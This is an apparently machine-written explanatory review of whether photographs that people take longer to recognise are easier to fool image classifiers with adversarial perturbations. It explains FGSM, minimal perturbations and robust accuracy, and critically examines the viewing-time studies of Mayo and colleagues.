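# Are images that people find hard to recognise easier to attack? Human difficulty and adversarial vulnerability in image classifiers

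## How difficulty for people and ease of attack are measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "banana" or "padlock". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from a large collection of labelled photographs. They do it well, but someone who can inspect such a network can often make it return a wrong label by changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. The size of the change needed varies from one photograph to the next. People recognise some objects when the photograph is shown for only a few hundredths of a second, need seconds for others, and sometimes never agree on what a picture shows. The question is whether, in a given set of photographs, those that people recognise slowly or disagree about need smaller changes to fool a classifier.

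### Classifiers, perturbations and norms

A classifier computes a class score, or logit, for each class and returns the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, without changing their order. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in this research, has 1,000 classes, so a classifier for it computes 1,000 scores per photograph. CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, has ten classes.

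A computer stores a photograph as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 of them, and researchers usually scale each to lie between 0 and 1. An adversarial perturbation is a second list of the same length, which an attacker computes and adds to the first to make the classifier return a wrong label. A norm is a rule for summarising the size of the whole perturbation as a single number. The letter ε (epsilon) stands for either the limit that an attacker or tester sets on that size or the length of the step that an attack takes.

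The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The two norms can rank the same pair of perturbations in opposite orders. Changing only one value, from 0 to 1, has size 1 under both norms. Shifting all 150,528 values by 4/255, or four of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, has an L-infinity size of only 0.016 but an L2 size of about 6.1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no such norm perfectly captures how similar two images look to a person. A finding about perturbations that are "small" under one norm may therefore not hold under another.

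### How an attack finds a perturbation

An attacker with full access to a network can work out how each pixel value affects its output. The usual starting point is the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label, and that developers try to make small in training. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image lists, for every pixel value, how fast the loss rises when that value goes up a little. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made an attack out of it that takes a single step:

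attacked image = x + ε·sign(gradient of the loss)

Here x is the original image, and "sign" keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, not its magnitude. Every pixel value moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. This is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such faint changes matter because their effects add up. Suppose that a class score were a weighted sum of the 150,528 pixel values, with every weight of size 0.01 (an invented figure). Shifting each value by 4/255 in the harmful direction would move the score by about 24. Shifts of the same size in random directions would typically move it by only about 0.06, because they nearly cancel. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to a given image it behaves enough like one for the attack to work. On an ImageNet photograph, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label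 from GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, with an ε of 0.007.

An iterated attack takes many small steps, whereas FGSM takes one. After each step, the attacker brings any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε back within that limit, and recomputes the gradient at the new image. Iterated attacks are slower than FGSM, but they are usually stronger because the best direction changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which appears in much of the later literature, is an iterated attack.

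FGSM is fast, but it is less suited to comparing photographs because, as Carlini and Wagner point out, it was not designed to find the smallest perturbation that works. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an iterative method that does look for the smallest perturbation and compared it with FGSM. On two ImageNet networks, FGSM's perturbations were on average roughly 13 and 25 times as large. The comparison put FGSM at a disadvantage because it used one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, and measured perturbations in L2, whereas FGSM works to an L-infinity limit. Searching for the smallest sufficient ε for each image would have narrowed the gap. Even so, a single gradient step is a rough measure of ease of attack, and some of the differences it shows between images may reflect how well one step happens to work on each.

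### The minimal perturbation of one image

The minimal perturbation of an image is the smallest one, measured by a stated norm, that changes the classifier's label. Its size is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. In practice, nobody can compute this distance exactly for a deep network, but a simple estimate explains a good deal about why some images are easy to attack.

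Call the highest class score z₁ and the second highest z₂. The output margin is the gap between them, m = z₁ − z₂, and the label flips when m falls to zero. Let g be the gradient of m, which lists how fast the margin changes with each pixel value. If the network is roughly linear near the image, then adding a perturbation r changes the margin to

m(x + r) ≈ m(x) + g·r

where g·r is the sum of the products of matching entries. Among all perturbations of L2 length d, the one that points straight against g lowers the margin the most, by d times the L2 norm of g. Setting that drop equal to the whole margin gives the distance:

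d ≈ m(x) / ‖g‖

The estimated distance to the decision boundary is the output margin divided by the norm of the margin's gradient. In an invented example, a clear photograph of a banana has an output margin of 6 and a dim photograph of a sandal has a margin of 1.5. The gradient norm is 3 for both, so each unit of L2 change can reduce the margin by 3. The estimated distance is therefore 6/3 = 2.0 for the banana and 1.5/3 = 0.5 for the sandal. Because the sandal's margin is smaller, an attacker needs only a quarter as much change to make the classifier mislabel it.

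The estimated distance depends on the steepness as much as on the lead. If the gradient at the sandal had norm 0.5, the sandal's distance would be 3.0, and the picture with the smaller margin would be the harder one to attack. A low margin therefore suggests that an attack will be easy but doesn't guarantee it. The class with the second-highest score may not be the nearest either. If a third class trails the sandal's score by 2 but the gap closes at a rate of 8 per unit of distance, the attacker reaches that class after a distance of 0.25. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) therefore computes the estimate against every other class and keeps the smallest value. It relates both this distance and the output margin to the depth at which a network reaches its final prediction.

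When the limit is on the L-infinity norm, an attacker who may change every pixel value by up to ε can lower the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g. The divisor is then that sum, known as the L1 norm. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) gives the general rule for pairing the norm that limits the attack with the norm used as the divisor. DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the linear estimate repeatedly. It steps to the estimated boundary, computes the gradient there, and steps again until the label changes.

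The size of the perturbation in a successful attack is an upper bound on the minimum needed, because a smaller perturbation might also have worked. This bound can be loose, and a failed attack gives no bound. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that, on some datasets, FGSM left some images correctly classified even at very large ε. An image may therefore appear robust only because the attack performed poorly on it.

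### Accuracy under attack

Much of the literature instead reports robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may use perturbations up to a stated size ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for images the classifier labels correctly before any attack, robust accuracy at ε is the share whose minimal perturbation is larger than ε. Four photographs with minimal perturbations of 0.5, 0.9, 2.0 and 3.0 give a robust accuracy of 50% at ε = 1, and so would four with 0.1, 0.1, 1.1 and 9.0. Because the percentage describes the whole set at one cut-off, it cannot rank the photographs by how easy they are to attack.

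The choice of cut-off also matters. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from its customary value for CIFAR-10 under the L2 norm, 17 defended classifiers shifted by at least five places in the ranking. They compared classifiers, but the choice of ε also affects comparisons between groups of photographs. At a large enough ε, an undefended network fails on easy and hard photographs alike, and at a tiny ε it still correctly classifies nearly all the photographs it got right before the attack. A difference in robust accuracy between the groups can therefore appear only at intermediate values of ε.

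Photographs that the classifier mislabels before any attack need separate treatment under either measurement. As Carlini and Wagner observe, the change required for these images is 0. Suppose that a network mislabels 5% of the photographs that people find easy and 40% of those they find hard. If an analyst enters 0 for every mislabelled photograph, the hard group will have the smaller average perturbation even when the correctly labelled photographs in the two groups are equally easy to attack. Robust accuracy has the same flaw, since a photograph mislabelled from the start counts as a failure at every ε. Lower clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images, could therefore be mistaken for vulnerability to attack.

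One remedy is to leave out the photographs that the network mislabels. This is simple, but it removes more hard photographs than easy ones and keeps only the hard ones that the network classifies correctly. Another is to measure the smallest change that would correct the label. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) puts correctly and incorrectly classified images on one scale by making the distance to the boundary positive when an image is on the correct side and negative when it is on the wrong side.

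Ease of attack also depends on how developers trained the network. In adversarial training, they attack the network as it learns and train it to label the attacked images correctly, so that small perturbations stop changing its answers. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with FGSM in 2014, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the procedure a firmer mathematical basis. Adversarial training makes networks harder to attack, but they still make more errors on attacked images than on unaltered ones. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four high-performing ImageNet classifiers trained this way. The best, Swin-L, correctly labels 79.7% of a sample of 1,000 unaltered images, and 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, at an L-infinity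 ε of 4/255. The average is lower across the 30 ImageNet models that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts on the public leaderboard RobustBench, with a mean accuracy under attack of 46.7% at the same ε. On unaltered images, these models' accuracy is on average 8.5 percentage points below that of ordinarily trained networks of matching design.

### Difficulty for people

Human difficulty has no single yardstick either, and the experiments use at least three.

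The most direct measure of human difficulty is exposure time. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) showed each photograph for a set time, between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed immediately by a mask, a scrambled pattern that disrupts further processing of the image. The viewer then picked the object's name from a list of 50. A photograph's minimum viewing time (MVT) is the shortest exposure at which at least half of the viewers choose correctly. Without the mask, people could keep working from the afterimage, and the time on screen would be a poor measure of the time they needed. The scale is coarse, with six exposures and none between a quarter of a second and 10 seconds. It also leaves out the difficulty of finding an object in a scene, because Mayo and colleagues cropped every photograph tightly around its target. Answers are marked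 against one official label, so MVT suits photographs that have one defensible answer.

Label disagreement measures difficulty without timing people. Researchers ask many people to label the same image and measure how much their answers vary, often using entropy, the sum of −p·log₂ p over the labels, where p is the share of people who chose each one. If everyone agrees, the entropy is 0. A nine-to-one split gives 0.47 bits and an even split between two labels gives 1 bit. This measure doesn't account for speed, so a murky photograph that everybody gets right after five seconds scores 0, the same as one they get right at a glance. Such photographs are common, since people in the laboratory version of the viewing-time experiment were nearly 100% accurate at 10 seconds. Disagreement can also come from the choice of labels. A picture of a mug on a desk divides people if both "mug" and "desk"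 are on the list, though nobody has trouble seeing either.

A third approach is to ask people how good an example of its class a picture is. This measure, called judged representativeness, captures how far an image is from what is typical of its class, which the other two measures can miss. But people who rate a picture as an example of "bird" already know that it shows a bird, so their ratings don't directly measure how hard it is to recognise. An ostrich, for example, is a poor example of a bird but very easy to identify. Mayo and colleagues noted that the photographs people recognised fastest looked more prototypical, but this was only an impression, and they did not collect ratings.

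A rank correlation can compare any of these measures with the size of the minimal perturbation. It ranks the photographs by each of the two measures and expresses how well the orders agree as a number from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no consistent trend) to 1 (identical). Because it uses only the order, the uneven steps between viewing times do not matter. If the photographs that take people longest to recognise are also the easiest to attack, the correlation between viewing time and minimal perturbation is negative.

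## Viewing time and the size of the perturbation needed

Mayo and colleagues ran the fullest direct test of the link. They measured how long people needed to recognise each of several thousand photographs, then attacked a classifier on the same photographs. Much smaller perturbations were enough to make the classifier mislabel the photographs that people needed longest to recognise. The direction of the link is clear, but its size is not, because they state no correlation coefficient and their attack failed on many photographs.

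### The photographs and the viewers

Half of the photographs came from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet, a test collection designed to be hard for classifiers. Mayo, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Growing ObjectNet*, explain that photographs from the web usually show objects in expected places and from their usual side, such as plates in kitchens and chairs upright, which may inflate a classifier's score. For ObjectNet, people photographed objects in their own homes, with the background, rotation and viewpoint deliberately varied.

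Mayo and colleagues chose 50 kinds of household object that appear in both ImageNet and ObjectNet and that people would not easily confuse, such as bananas, padlocks, hair dryers and teddy bears. They took 50 photographs of each kind from each collection, 5,000 in all, and later removed 229 because they were mislabelled, were badly cropped or had been seen twice by the same worker. That left 2,356 photographs from ImageNet and 2,415 from ObjectNet.

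The tight cropping makes the pictures easier for both people and machines. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis of the collection, found that classifiers did roughly 20 to 30% better on isolated ObjectNet objects than on whole scenes. For the ObjectNet half, Mayo and colleagues also picked only photographs with the cropped object centred and clear. Their results may therefore not carry over to cluttered scenes.

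The viewers were 2,647 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They saw photographs for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. People typically take about 250 milliseconds to start an eye movement, so the five shorter exposures allowed only a single look. Seven people saw each photograph at each exposure, and nobody saw the same photograph twice. This gave 42 answers per photograph and 200,382 in total.

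An exposure counts as long enough when at least four of the seven viewers pick the right name. Lucky guesses have little effect, since a random choice among 50 names is right 2% of the time, but seven viewers is a small sample. If 60% of all people would recognise a certain photograph at 100 milliseconds, there is a 29% chance that fewer than four of the seven will, and the photograph may then end up in a harder group than it belongs in. Mayo and colleagues also give each photograph a difficulty score from 0 to 42, the number of wrong answers across all exposures. The score is finer than MVT, but a distracted viewer's mistake adds as much to it as a mistake by someone who didn't have time to see the object.

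Home computers were another source of error, so Mayo and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 12 people and 200 of the photographs, using a high-speed camera to confirm the screen's timing. At 17 milliseconds, the laboratory viewers were only about half as accurate as the online workers, probably because slow home monitors show the image for about twice as long as intended. At 10 seconds, the laboratory viewers did about ten percentage points better, and Mayo and colleagues suspect that the online workers were more distracted. Accuracy did not differ significantly at the exposures in between.

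The laboratory check supports the middle of the scale better than its two ends. It is weak evidence for the MVT of any single photograph, because only three people saw each one at each exposure. It also covered four exposures, while the final online data have six. The extra two may have been added later. An earlier workshop version of the study by Mayo and colleagues used 133,588 judgments, which is exactly 28 for each of the 4,771 photographs, or seven viewers at each of four exposures.

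### Mostly easy photographs

People recognised most of the photographs very quickly. Mayo and colleagues estimate that images easy for people account for slightly under 90% of what the usual accuracy figures measure. ObjectNet is about as easy for people as ImageNet, even though its makers set out to avoid the biases of web photographs. A pilot with 340 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, found a similar skew towards easy images.

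The skew leaves few photographs at the hard end, where they matter most for the comparison with attacks. Mayo and colleagues do not list the group sizes, but their accuracy tables allow an estimate. For example, every percentage for ImageNet photographs with an MVT of 17 milliseconds corresponds to a whole number of photographs out of 160. Similar arithmetic for the other groups gives about 1,580 photographs with an MVT of 17 or 50 milliseconds, 1,110 with one of 100 to 250 milliseconds, and 590 that needed 10 seconds. These add up to about 3,300 of the 4,771 photographs. Some of the missing ones may be photographs that most viewers could not name even after 10 seconds, but Mayo and colleagues do not explain the difference.

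Even without an attack, classifiers also make more mistakes on photographs that people take longer to recognise. The table gives clean accuracy for two networks. ResNet-50 is a widely used 50-layer design. CLIP was trained on images paired with text, and the version here is one of the largest that Mayo and colleagues tested.

| Minimum viewing time | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ObjectNet | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, ObjectNet |
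|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 ms | 94.4% | 80.3% | 98.1% | 96.6% |
| 50 ms | 95.5% | 79.7% | 96.9% | 94.2% |
| 100 ms | 85.2% | 62.9% | 91.5% | 91.1% |
| 150 ms | 84.7% | 53.3% | 92.6% | 85.2% |
| 250 ms | 79.6% | 44.8% | 89.2% | 80.5% |
| 10 s | 64.7% | 27.0% | 73.9% | 70.1% |

With 10 seconds to look, the laboratory viewers were almost perfect even on the hardest photographs. The objects are familiar, so recognising them takes time rather than expert knowledge. Simon Kornblith, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who took no part in the study, contrasts this with standard benchmarks in MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* (2023). He says much of the difficulty in those benchmarks comes from obscure content, such as dog breeds that the average person cannot name.

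### The attack and its main result

Mayo and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 that they had trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with 90 passes through the training photographs. They had then retrained only its final part to choose among the 50 household objects. For each photograph, they looked for the smallest ε at which a single FGSM step changed the model's label. They tried values up to 0.02 in increments of 0.0000125, then up to 2.5 in increments of 0.005.

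These values of ε are hard to compare with the 4/255 common in other work because Mayo and colleagues do not state the units. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a change of 2.5 would be larger than the whole range from black to white. Networks like ResNet-50 usually take rescaled pixel values that span a range of more than 4, which would explain the upper limit. The units make little difference when ranking the photographs against one another.

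The network labelled 3,296 of the 4,771 photographs correctly, and the search found a sufficient ε for 2,815 of those. Among these 2,815, photographs with a longer minimum viewing time needed much smaller perturbations. The comparison excludes photographs that the network mislabelled without a perturbation, so the fall in clean accuracy at longer viewing times cannot fully explain this difference.

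Combining the two collections could have produced a false trend in another way. ResNet-50 does worse on ObjectNet, so even its correct answers there may have smaller margins. ObjectNet also supplies more of the slow photographs, about 58% of the 10-second group against 42% of the 17-millisecond group. A difference between the collections could therefore be mistaken for an effect of viewing time. The accuracy figures suggest that this had little or no effect. Once the photographs that ResNet-50 mislabelled are excluded, ObjectNet's estimated share is 38% in the fastest group, 37% in the slowest and between about 35% and 44% in the others.

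The mix of objects is harder to rule out as an explanation for the trend. Some classes are much harder for people to recognise than others, and those classes may also be easy to attack for unrelated reasons. Mayo and colleagues do not report whether the trend holds within a single class, such as padlocks.

### How far to trust the measurement

The search found no sufficient ε for 481 (15%) of the correctly labelled photographs, and Mayo and colleagues left these out. Because these photographs were among the most robust, leaving them out makes the reported difference between easy and hard photographs too small if people found most of the excluded ones easy, and too large if people found most of them hard. Mayo and colleagues don't break down the excluded photographs by viewing time.

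The 481 photographs on which FGSM failed may tend to be the easy ones. When a network is almost certain of the correct label, the loss and its gradient are close to zero. Rounding can then make the gradient exactly zero, which leaves FGSM with no direction in which to change the image. If the network is most certain about clear and typical photographs, the attack would fail on those. One remedy would be to rank the 481 photographs as harder to attack than all the rest and compute a rank correlation over the full set. This would still be imperfect, because an iterated attack might succeed at a small ε where a single step fails at any size.

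A more serious concern is how Mayo and colleagues set the search range. They write in the appendix that one must choose it by trial and error "to yield interesting and significant results". The range determines which photographs drop out of the analysis. A researcher who tries several ranges and keeps the one with the clearest pattern will tend to report a stronger pattern than the data support. The appendix does not list the ranges they tried and rejected.

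It is also unclear whether the network had already been trained on the ImageNet photographs used to test it. Mayo and colleagues tested it on all 50 photographs per class from ImageNet's validation set, which researchers normally hold back for checking a network. Yet they write that they fine-tuned the network "using the ImageNet training and validation set". This may only mean that they trained on the training set and monitored progress on the validation set, which is normal practice. If they trained on both, the network's output margins on the photographs they later attacked may have been larger than on new ones.

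The damage would probably be limited. Fine-tuning changed only the last part of the network, and the ResNet-50 in the table still mislabels more than a third of the slowest ImageNet photographs, which it would be unlikely to do if it had memorised them. The ObjectNet half should avoid the problem, since ObjectNet's licence forbids training on it. A separate attack result for ObjectNet would be a cleaner test, but Mayo and colleagues describe only the combined result.

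They show the main result as a plot and describe the perturbations for hard images as "much smaller", but the text gives no correlation coefficient, average ε or ratio between groups. Random error in the viewing times and in the attack would normally make the measured link weaker than the real one, while choosing the search range based on the results would make it look stronger. We can't tell which effect is larger without the coefficient and a range fixed in advance.

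These results come from a one-step attack on one ResNet-50, trained once in the ordinary way. A photograph close to this network's decision boundary may be further from the boundary of a network with another design. The photographs and their viewing times are public, so another group could repeat the comparison with an iterated attack on several networks without recruiting new viewers.

### Photographs that the network mislabelled

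Mayo and colleagues also tested the 1,475 photographs that the network got wrong. They expected the hard ones to lie further from the decision boundary, so that correcting the label would take a larger change. To test this, they ran the procedure in reverse, with two gradient steps, and looked for the smallest ε that made the network return the correct label.

They managed to correct 1,114 of the photographs, about three quarters, but could not confirm the hypothesis. The average ε in each viewing-time group had a wide margin of error, which they attribute to the smaller number of photographs.

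The limits of the search may also have contributed. Mayo and colleagues stopped this search at an ε of 0.05, but went up to 2.5 when attacking correctly labelled photographs. The 361 photographs they failed to correct probably include many of those furthest from the right answer. If the hypothesis is true, people should find many of these photographs hard, and leaving them out would hide the trend they were looking for. The failure to confirm the hypothesis is therefore weak evidence against it. The link between viewing time and ease of attack is supported only for the 69% of photographs that the network labelled correctly.

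### Predicting viewing time from the network

Collecting viewing times from people is expensive. In *Measuring image difficulty under limited presentation time*, a thesis from the same project, Lin (2022) therefore proposes network-based measures that could stand in for human difficulty. The size of the perturbation is one candidate. Mayo and colleagues calculated two more from the same ResNet-50.

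The c-score, or consistency score, reflects how early in training the network learns to label a photograph correctly. Mayo and colleagues estimated it by testing the network on every photograph after each of the 90 passes through the training data and taking the share of passes after which the answer was right. Prediction depth is the layer at which the network reaches its final answer. To find it, they attached a simple classifier at each of 16 points along the network and looked for the point from which all later classifiers agreed with the final label.

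The network took longer to learn the photographs that people took longer to recognise, and its predictions for them settled at deeper layers. Both patterns appeared only for photographs that the finished network labelled correctly. Among mislabelled photographs, the c-score was low whatever the viewing time. The three measurements are not independent, because they come from one trained network and any peculiarity of that network could affect them all.

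Network depth and human speed are similarly related in a different task. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) compares people with VGGT, a neural network, at judging which objects have the same three-dimensional shape. The more layers VGGT needed to solve a trial, the longer people took to answer it correctly. People were also more accurate on trials where VGGT was more confident. When trials were sorted into 30 groups by VGGT's confidence, that confidence accounted for 69% of the variation in human accuracy across groups. The figure for single trials would be lower, because averaging within groups removes much of the noise. The comparison supports the idea that a network's internal processing can track human difficulty, but it cannot support the result for perturbations because it involves no attack.

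Mayo and colleagues then tested how well the c-score, prediction depth and ε together could predict human difficulty. They sorted the photographs by viewing time into short (17 or 50 milliseconds), medium (100 to 250 milliseconds) and long (10 seconds) groups. They then used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which group an item belongs to, and placed 47.7% of the photographs correctly. They describe this result as above chance but with plenty of room for improvement.

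The regression's 47.7% accuracy is better than picking one of the three groups at random, which would be right a third of the time, but no better than always answering "short". The groups are unequal, and by the estimate from the accuracy tables, about 48% of the photographs fall in the short group. If the regression covered only photographs that the network labelled correctly, as the ε measurements did, that share would be about 57%, and always answering "short" would do clearly better than the regression. The 47.7% is evidence of predictive power only if Mayo and colleagues gave the three groups equal weight, and they do not mention doing so.

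In the introduction to the same paper, Mayo and colleagues make what sounds like a stronger claim, that the three measures together account for about half of the variance in difficulty. They give no separate calculation of the variance explained, and the accuracy figure cannot support the claim because accuracy is a different quantity. Always answering "short", for example, would be right for about 48% of the photographs but would explain none of the variance, since the answer never changes. A year earlier, in *Growing ObjectNet*, they had gone further and written that the measures predict viewing time "with high accuracy". That is hard to reconcile with a method that puts more than half of the photographs in the wrong group.

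The regression also doesn't isolate ε's contribution. Mayo and colleagues report only the accuracy for all three measures combined, so ε may contribute most of whatever predictive power there is, or almost none once the other two measures are in the model.

### No simple visual cause

Mayo and colleagues found no correlation between minimum viewing time and the annotations in ImageNet-X. In that dataset, people marked ImageNet photographs for 16 ways in which a picture can be unusual, including pose, background, colour, brightness and partial view. They were testing whether such features account for human difficulty, since dim light or an awkward angle might make a photograph both slow to recognise and easy to attack.

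Annotators marked pose in 21.4% of the photographs that people recognised at 17 milliseconds and in 22.7% of those that took 10 seconds. The share marked for unusual backgrounds rose from 20.7% to 27.3%, and the share marked for patterns fell from 27.6% to 19.4%. But the fastest group had only about 145 photographs and the slowest had 242, so differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

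From looking at the photographs, Mayo and colleagues had the impression that the hard ones more often had difficult lighting or something in front of the object. But the annotators marked darkness in at most 1.2% of any group and a blocking object in at most 0.6%, which is too few cases to reveal a link with either feature. The viewers also saw tight crops, so an annotation about the background or the size of the object may describe something that the crop had removed or changed.

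The null result is therefore most informative about common features such as pose and colour. It makes any one of these less likely to explain why people need longer to recognise some photographs, and so less likely to explain the link with vulnerability to attack. A combination of features could still be responsible, as could a cause that the annotators had no category for. Mayo and colleagues suspect that hard photographs are atypical in many different ways.

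### Later tests

*Image recognition time for humans predicts adversarial vulnerability for models*, a follow-up by the same group, compares accuracy over a range of attack strengths and again finds that images people recognise quickly are more robust. Cummings (2024) extended the viewing-time research in *Characterizing Image Recognition Difficulty in Artificial and Biological Visual Processing* and began looking for signs of image difficulty in brain scans.

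No other group appears to have repeated the attack on the viewing-time photographs. The closest independent test is in *L-WISE* (2024), which presents a method for teaching people to recognise unfamiliar categories by choosing and enhancing the images they see. Because the method needs a prediction of how hard each image will be, its developers calculated the c-score, prediction depth and minimum perturbation as Mayo and colleagues did, and used them to predict people's mistakes on ImageNet photographs of animals. Viewers chose among 16 kinds of animal, and difficulty was measured by whether they answered correctly.

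A simpler measure, the logit for the correct class, predicted people's answers significantly better than any of the other measures alone, and better than all of them combined. This logit is the score a network gives to the right answer, and here it came from a ResNet-50 made robust to perturbations.

The comparison shows that the size of the perturbation is not the best guide to human difficulty, though it may still be informative. It doesn't test the original finding directly, because the photographs, the choice of labels and the measure of difficulty all differ. But it does weaken the case for using ease of attack as a stand-in for human viewing times. Anyone with a robust network can get the logit in one pass, without running an attack, and will probably predict better which images people find hard.

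## Accuracy under attack and the benefit of defences

Mayo and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that would fool their network, but the search failed on 481 photographs, which they had to leave out. *Image recognition time for humans predicts adversarial vulnerability for models*, which the same group presented at a 2022 workshop on machine learning safety, avoids this problem by measuring accuracy instead. They attacked photographs at a range of strengths (ε), plotted how accuracy fell as ε rose, and compared the areas under the curves for photographs with different viewing times. A photograph that the network classifies correctly under every attack stays in the analysis and adds to the area for its viewing time.

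Classifiers are more robust to attack on photographs that people recognise quickly than on those that take people several seconds, and defences improve robustness significantly more on the easy photographs. The abstract gives no figures for either finding and doesn't name the models, attacks or defences. Both findings depend on the area measure, which favours any group of photographs that a classifier labels accurately before the attack begins.

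### Unequal starting points

Each curve starts at the group's clean accuracy, so one group can have a smaller area under its curve even when the correctly labelled photographs in both groups are equally easy to attack. In the later results of Mayo and colleagues, ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet photographs falls from 94.4% in the easy (17-millisecond) group to 64.7% in the hard (10-second) group. Suppose that an attack of any given strength overturned the same share of the correct labels in both groups. At the strength that overturned half of them, accuracy would be about 47% for the easy group and 32% for the hard group. At every ε, the hard group's accuracy would be 64.7/94.4, or about 69%, of the easy group's, so the area under its curve would also be about 69% as large.

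On the ObjectNet photographs, ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 80.3% on the easy group to 27.0% on the hard group, so the hard group's area would be about 34% of the easy group's. The large CLIP model is more accurate on hard photographs, and on ImageNet its hard group's area would be 75% of the easy group's. CLIP's robustness would therefore look more even across viewing times than ResNet-50's, even if the two networks differed only in clean accuracy.

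For ResNet-50 on the ImageNet photographs, a ratio well below 69% would suggest that the hard photographs are easier to attack. A ratio near 69% would show only that the network makes more mistakes on them even without an attack. The abstract gives no ratio and doesn't mention any correction for clean accuracy.

### Dividing by clean accuracy

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, propose a correction. If f(ε) is the accuracy under an attack of strength ε, and the test runs from ε₀ to ε₁, their normalised area is

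R = (area under f between ε₀ and ε₁) / (f(ε₀) × (ε₁ − ε₀))

When ε₀ is 0, f(ε₀) is the clean accuracy, and R is the share of that accuracy the classifier keeps, averaged over the range of attacks. R is 1 if the attacks never lower accuracy and close to 0 if even very weak attacks overturn nearly every correct label. In the example above, R is the same for both groups.

R is closely related to the minimal perturbation. Suppose that ε ranges from 0 to 1 and that an attack that succeeds on a photograph at one ε also succeeds at every larger ε. A correctly labelled photograph with a minimal perturbation of 0.3 then stays correctly labelled over 30% of the range, and one with a minimal perturbation above 1 stays correctly labelled over all of it. R is the average of these percentages over the photographs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The plain area is the clean accuracy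 multiplied by R, so it combines two quantities that this research needs to separate.

The mixture can reverse a comparison. If R were 0.40 for the easy ImageNet photographs and 0.50 for the hard ones (invented figures), the hard ones would be more robust among photographs the network labels correctly. But the plain areas would be 0.944 × 0.40 = 0.38 for the easy group and 0.647 × 0.50 = 0.32 for the hard group, making the easy group appear more robust.

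Kunhardt and colleagues had to normalise for clean accuracy to compare networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. ResNet-50 reached about 99% clean accuracy on MNIST but only about 80% on CIFAR-10. For each collection, they trained 20 networks of each of three designs and attacked them with FGSM at values of ε up to 0.3. The MNIST networks were still more robust after normalisation in almost every comparison, so their higher clean accuracy did not fully explain the difference.

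They then blended digits with CIFAR-10 photographs in equal parts, and trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object. The networks that named the digit were generally more robust, although both sets saw the same kind of image. Ease of attack therefore depends partly on what the classifier has to decide, so a fair comparison between easy and hard photographs should use the same labels for both. The viewing-time photographs meet this condition because every group draws on the same 50 objects.

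Normalisation does not settle which range of attack strengths to use. As with robust accuracy, only intermediate strengths can separate the groups. R also describes only the photographs that the classifier labels correctly without an attack. For ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, these make up 27% of the slowest group, and they may not be typical of the rest.

The later comparison of minimal perturbations, which also covered only correctly labelled photographs, is better evidence than the difference in plain area. The workshop's first finding agrees with that comparison but adds little independent support, because it lacks the ratio or a normalised area.

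### Do defences help easy images more?

The unequal starting points also affect the finding about defences. If a defence raises R from 0.1 to 0.5 for both groups of ImageNet photographs and leaves clean accuracy unchanged, the plain area rises by 0.38 for the easy group and 0.26 for the hard one. The defence appears to help easy photographs 46% more, although it gives the correctly labelled photographs in both groups the same protection. Adversarial training usually also lowers clean accuracy, and if most of the new mistakes are on hard photographs, the hard group's area will rise even less.

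Independent evidence suggests that adversarial training protects some classes much better than others. At the values of ε common in robustness tests, an undefended network mislabels nearly everything, so a defended network's robust accuracy on a class roughly equals the gain from the defence. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) starts from a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, with robust accuracies of 24.2% and 30.9% on its two hardest classes, compared with an average of about 52% over all classes. *FERD* (2025), which proposes another method for reducing such differences, treats them as an inevitable result of improving overall robustness.

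The differences between classes may or may not grow as defences improve, depending on how they are measured. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, compared 17 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers without attacking them. They scored each image by the gap between the probability of the correct class and the highest probability of any other class, which gives a lower bound on the L2 perturbation needed to change the classifier's answer, and averaged the scores by class. "Cat" had the lowest average in 13 of the 17 classifiers and "dog" in the other four, while "automobile" had the highest in ten. They found that the gap between the best and worst classes tended to be larger in the more robust classifiers, and conclude that robustness and fairness between classes are in tension.

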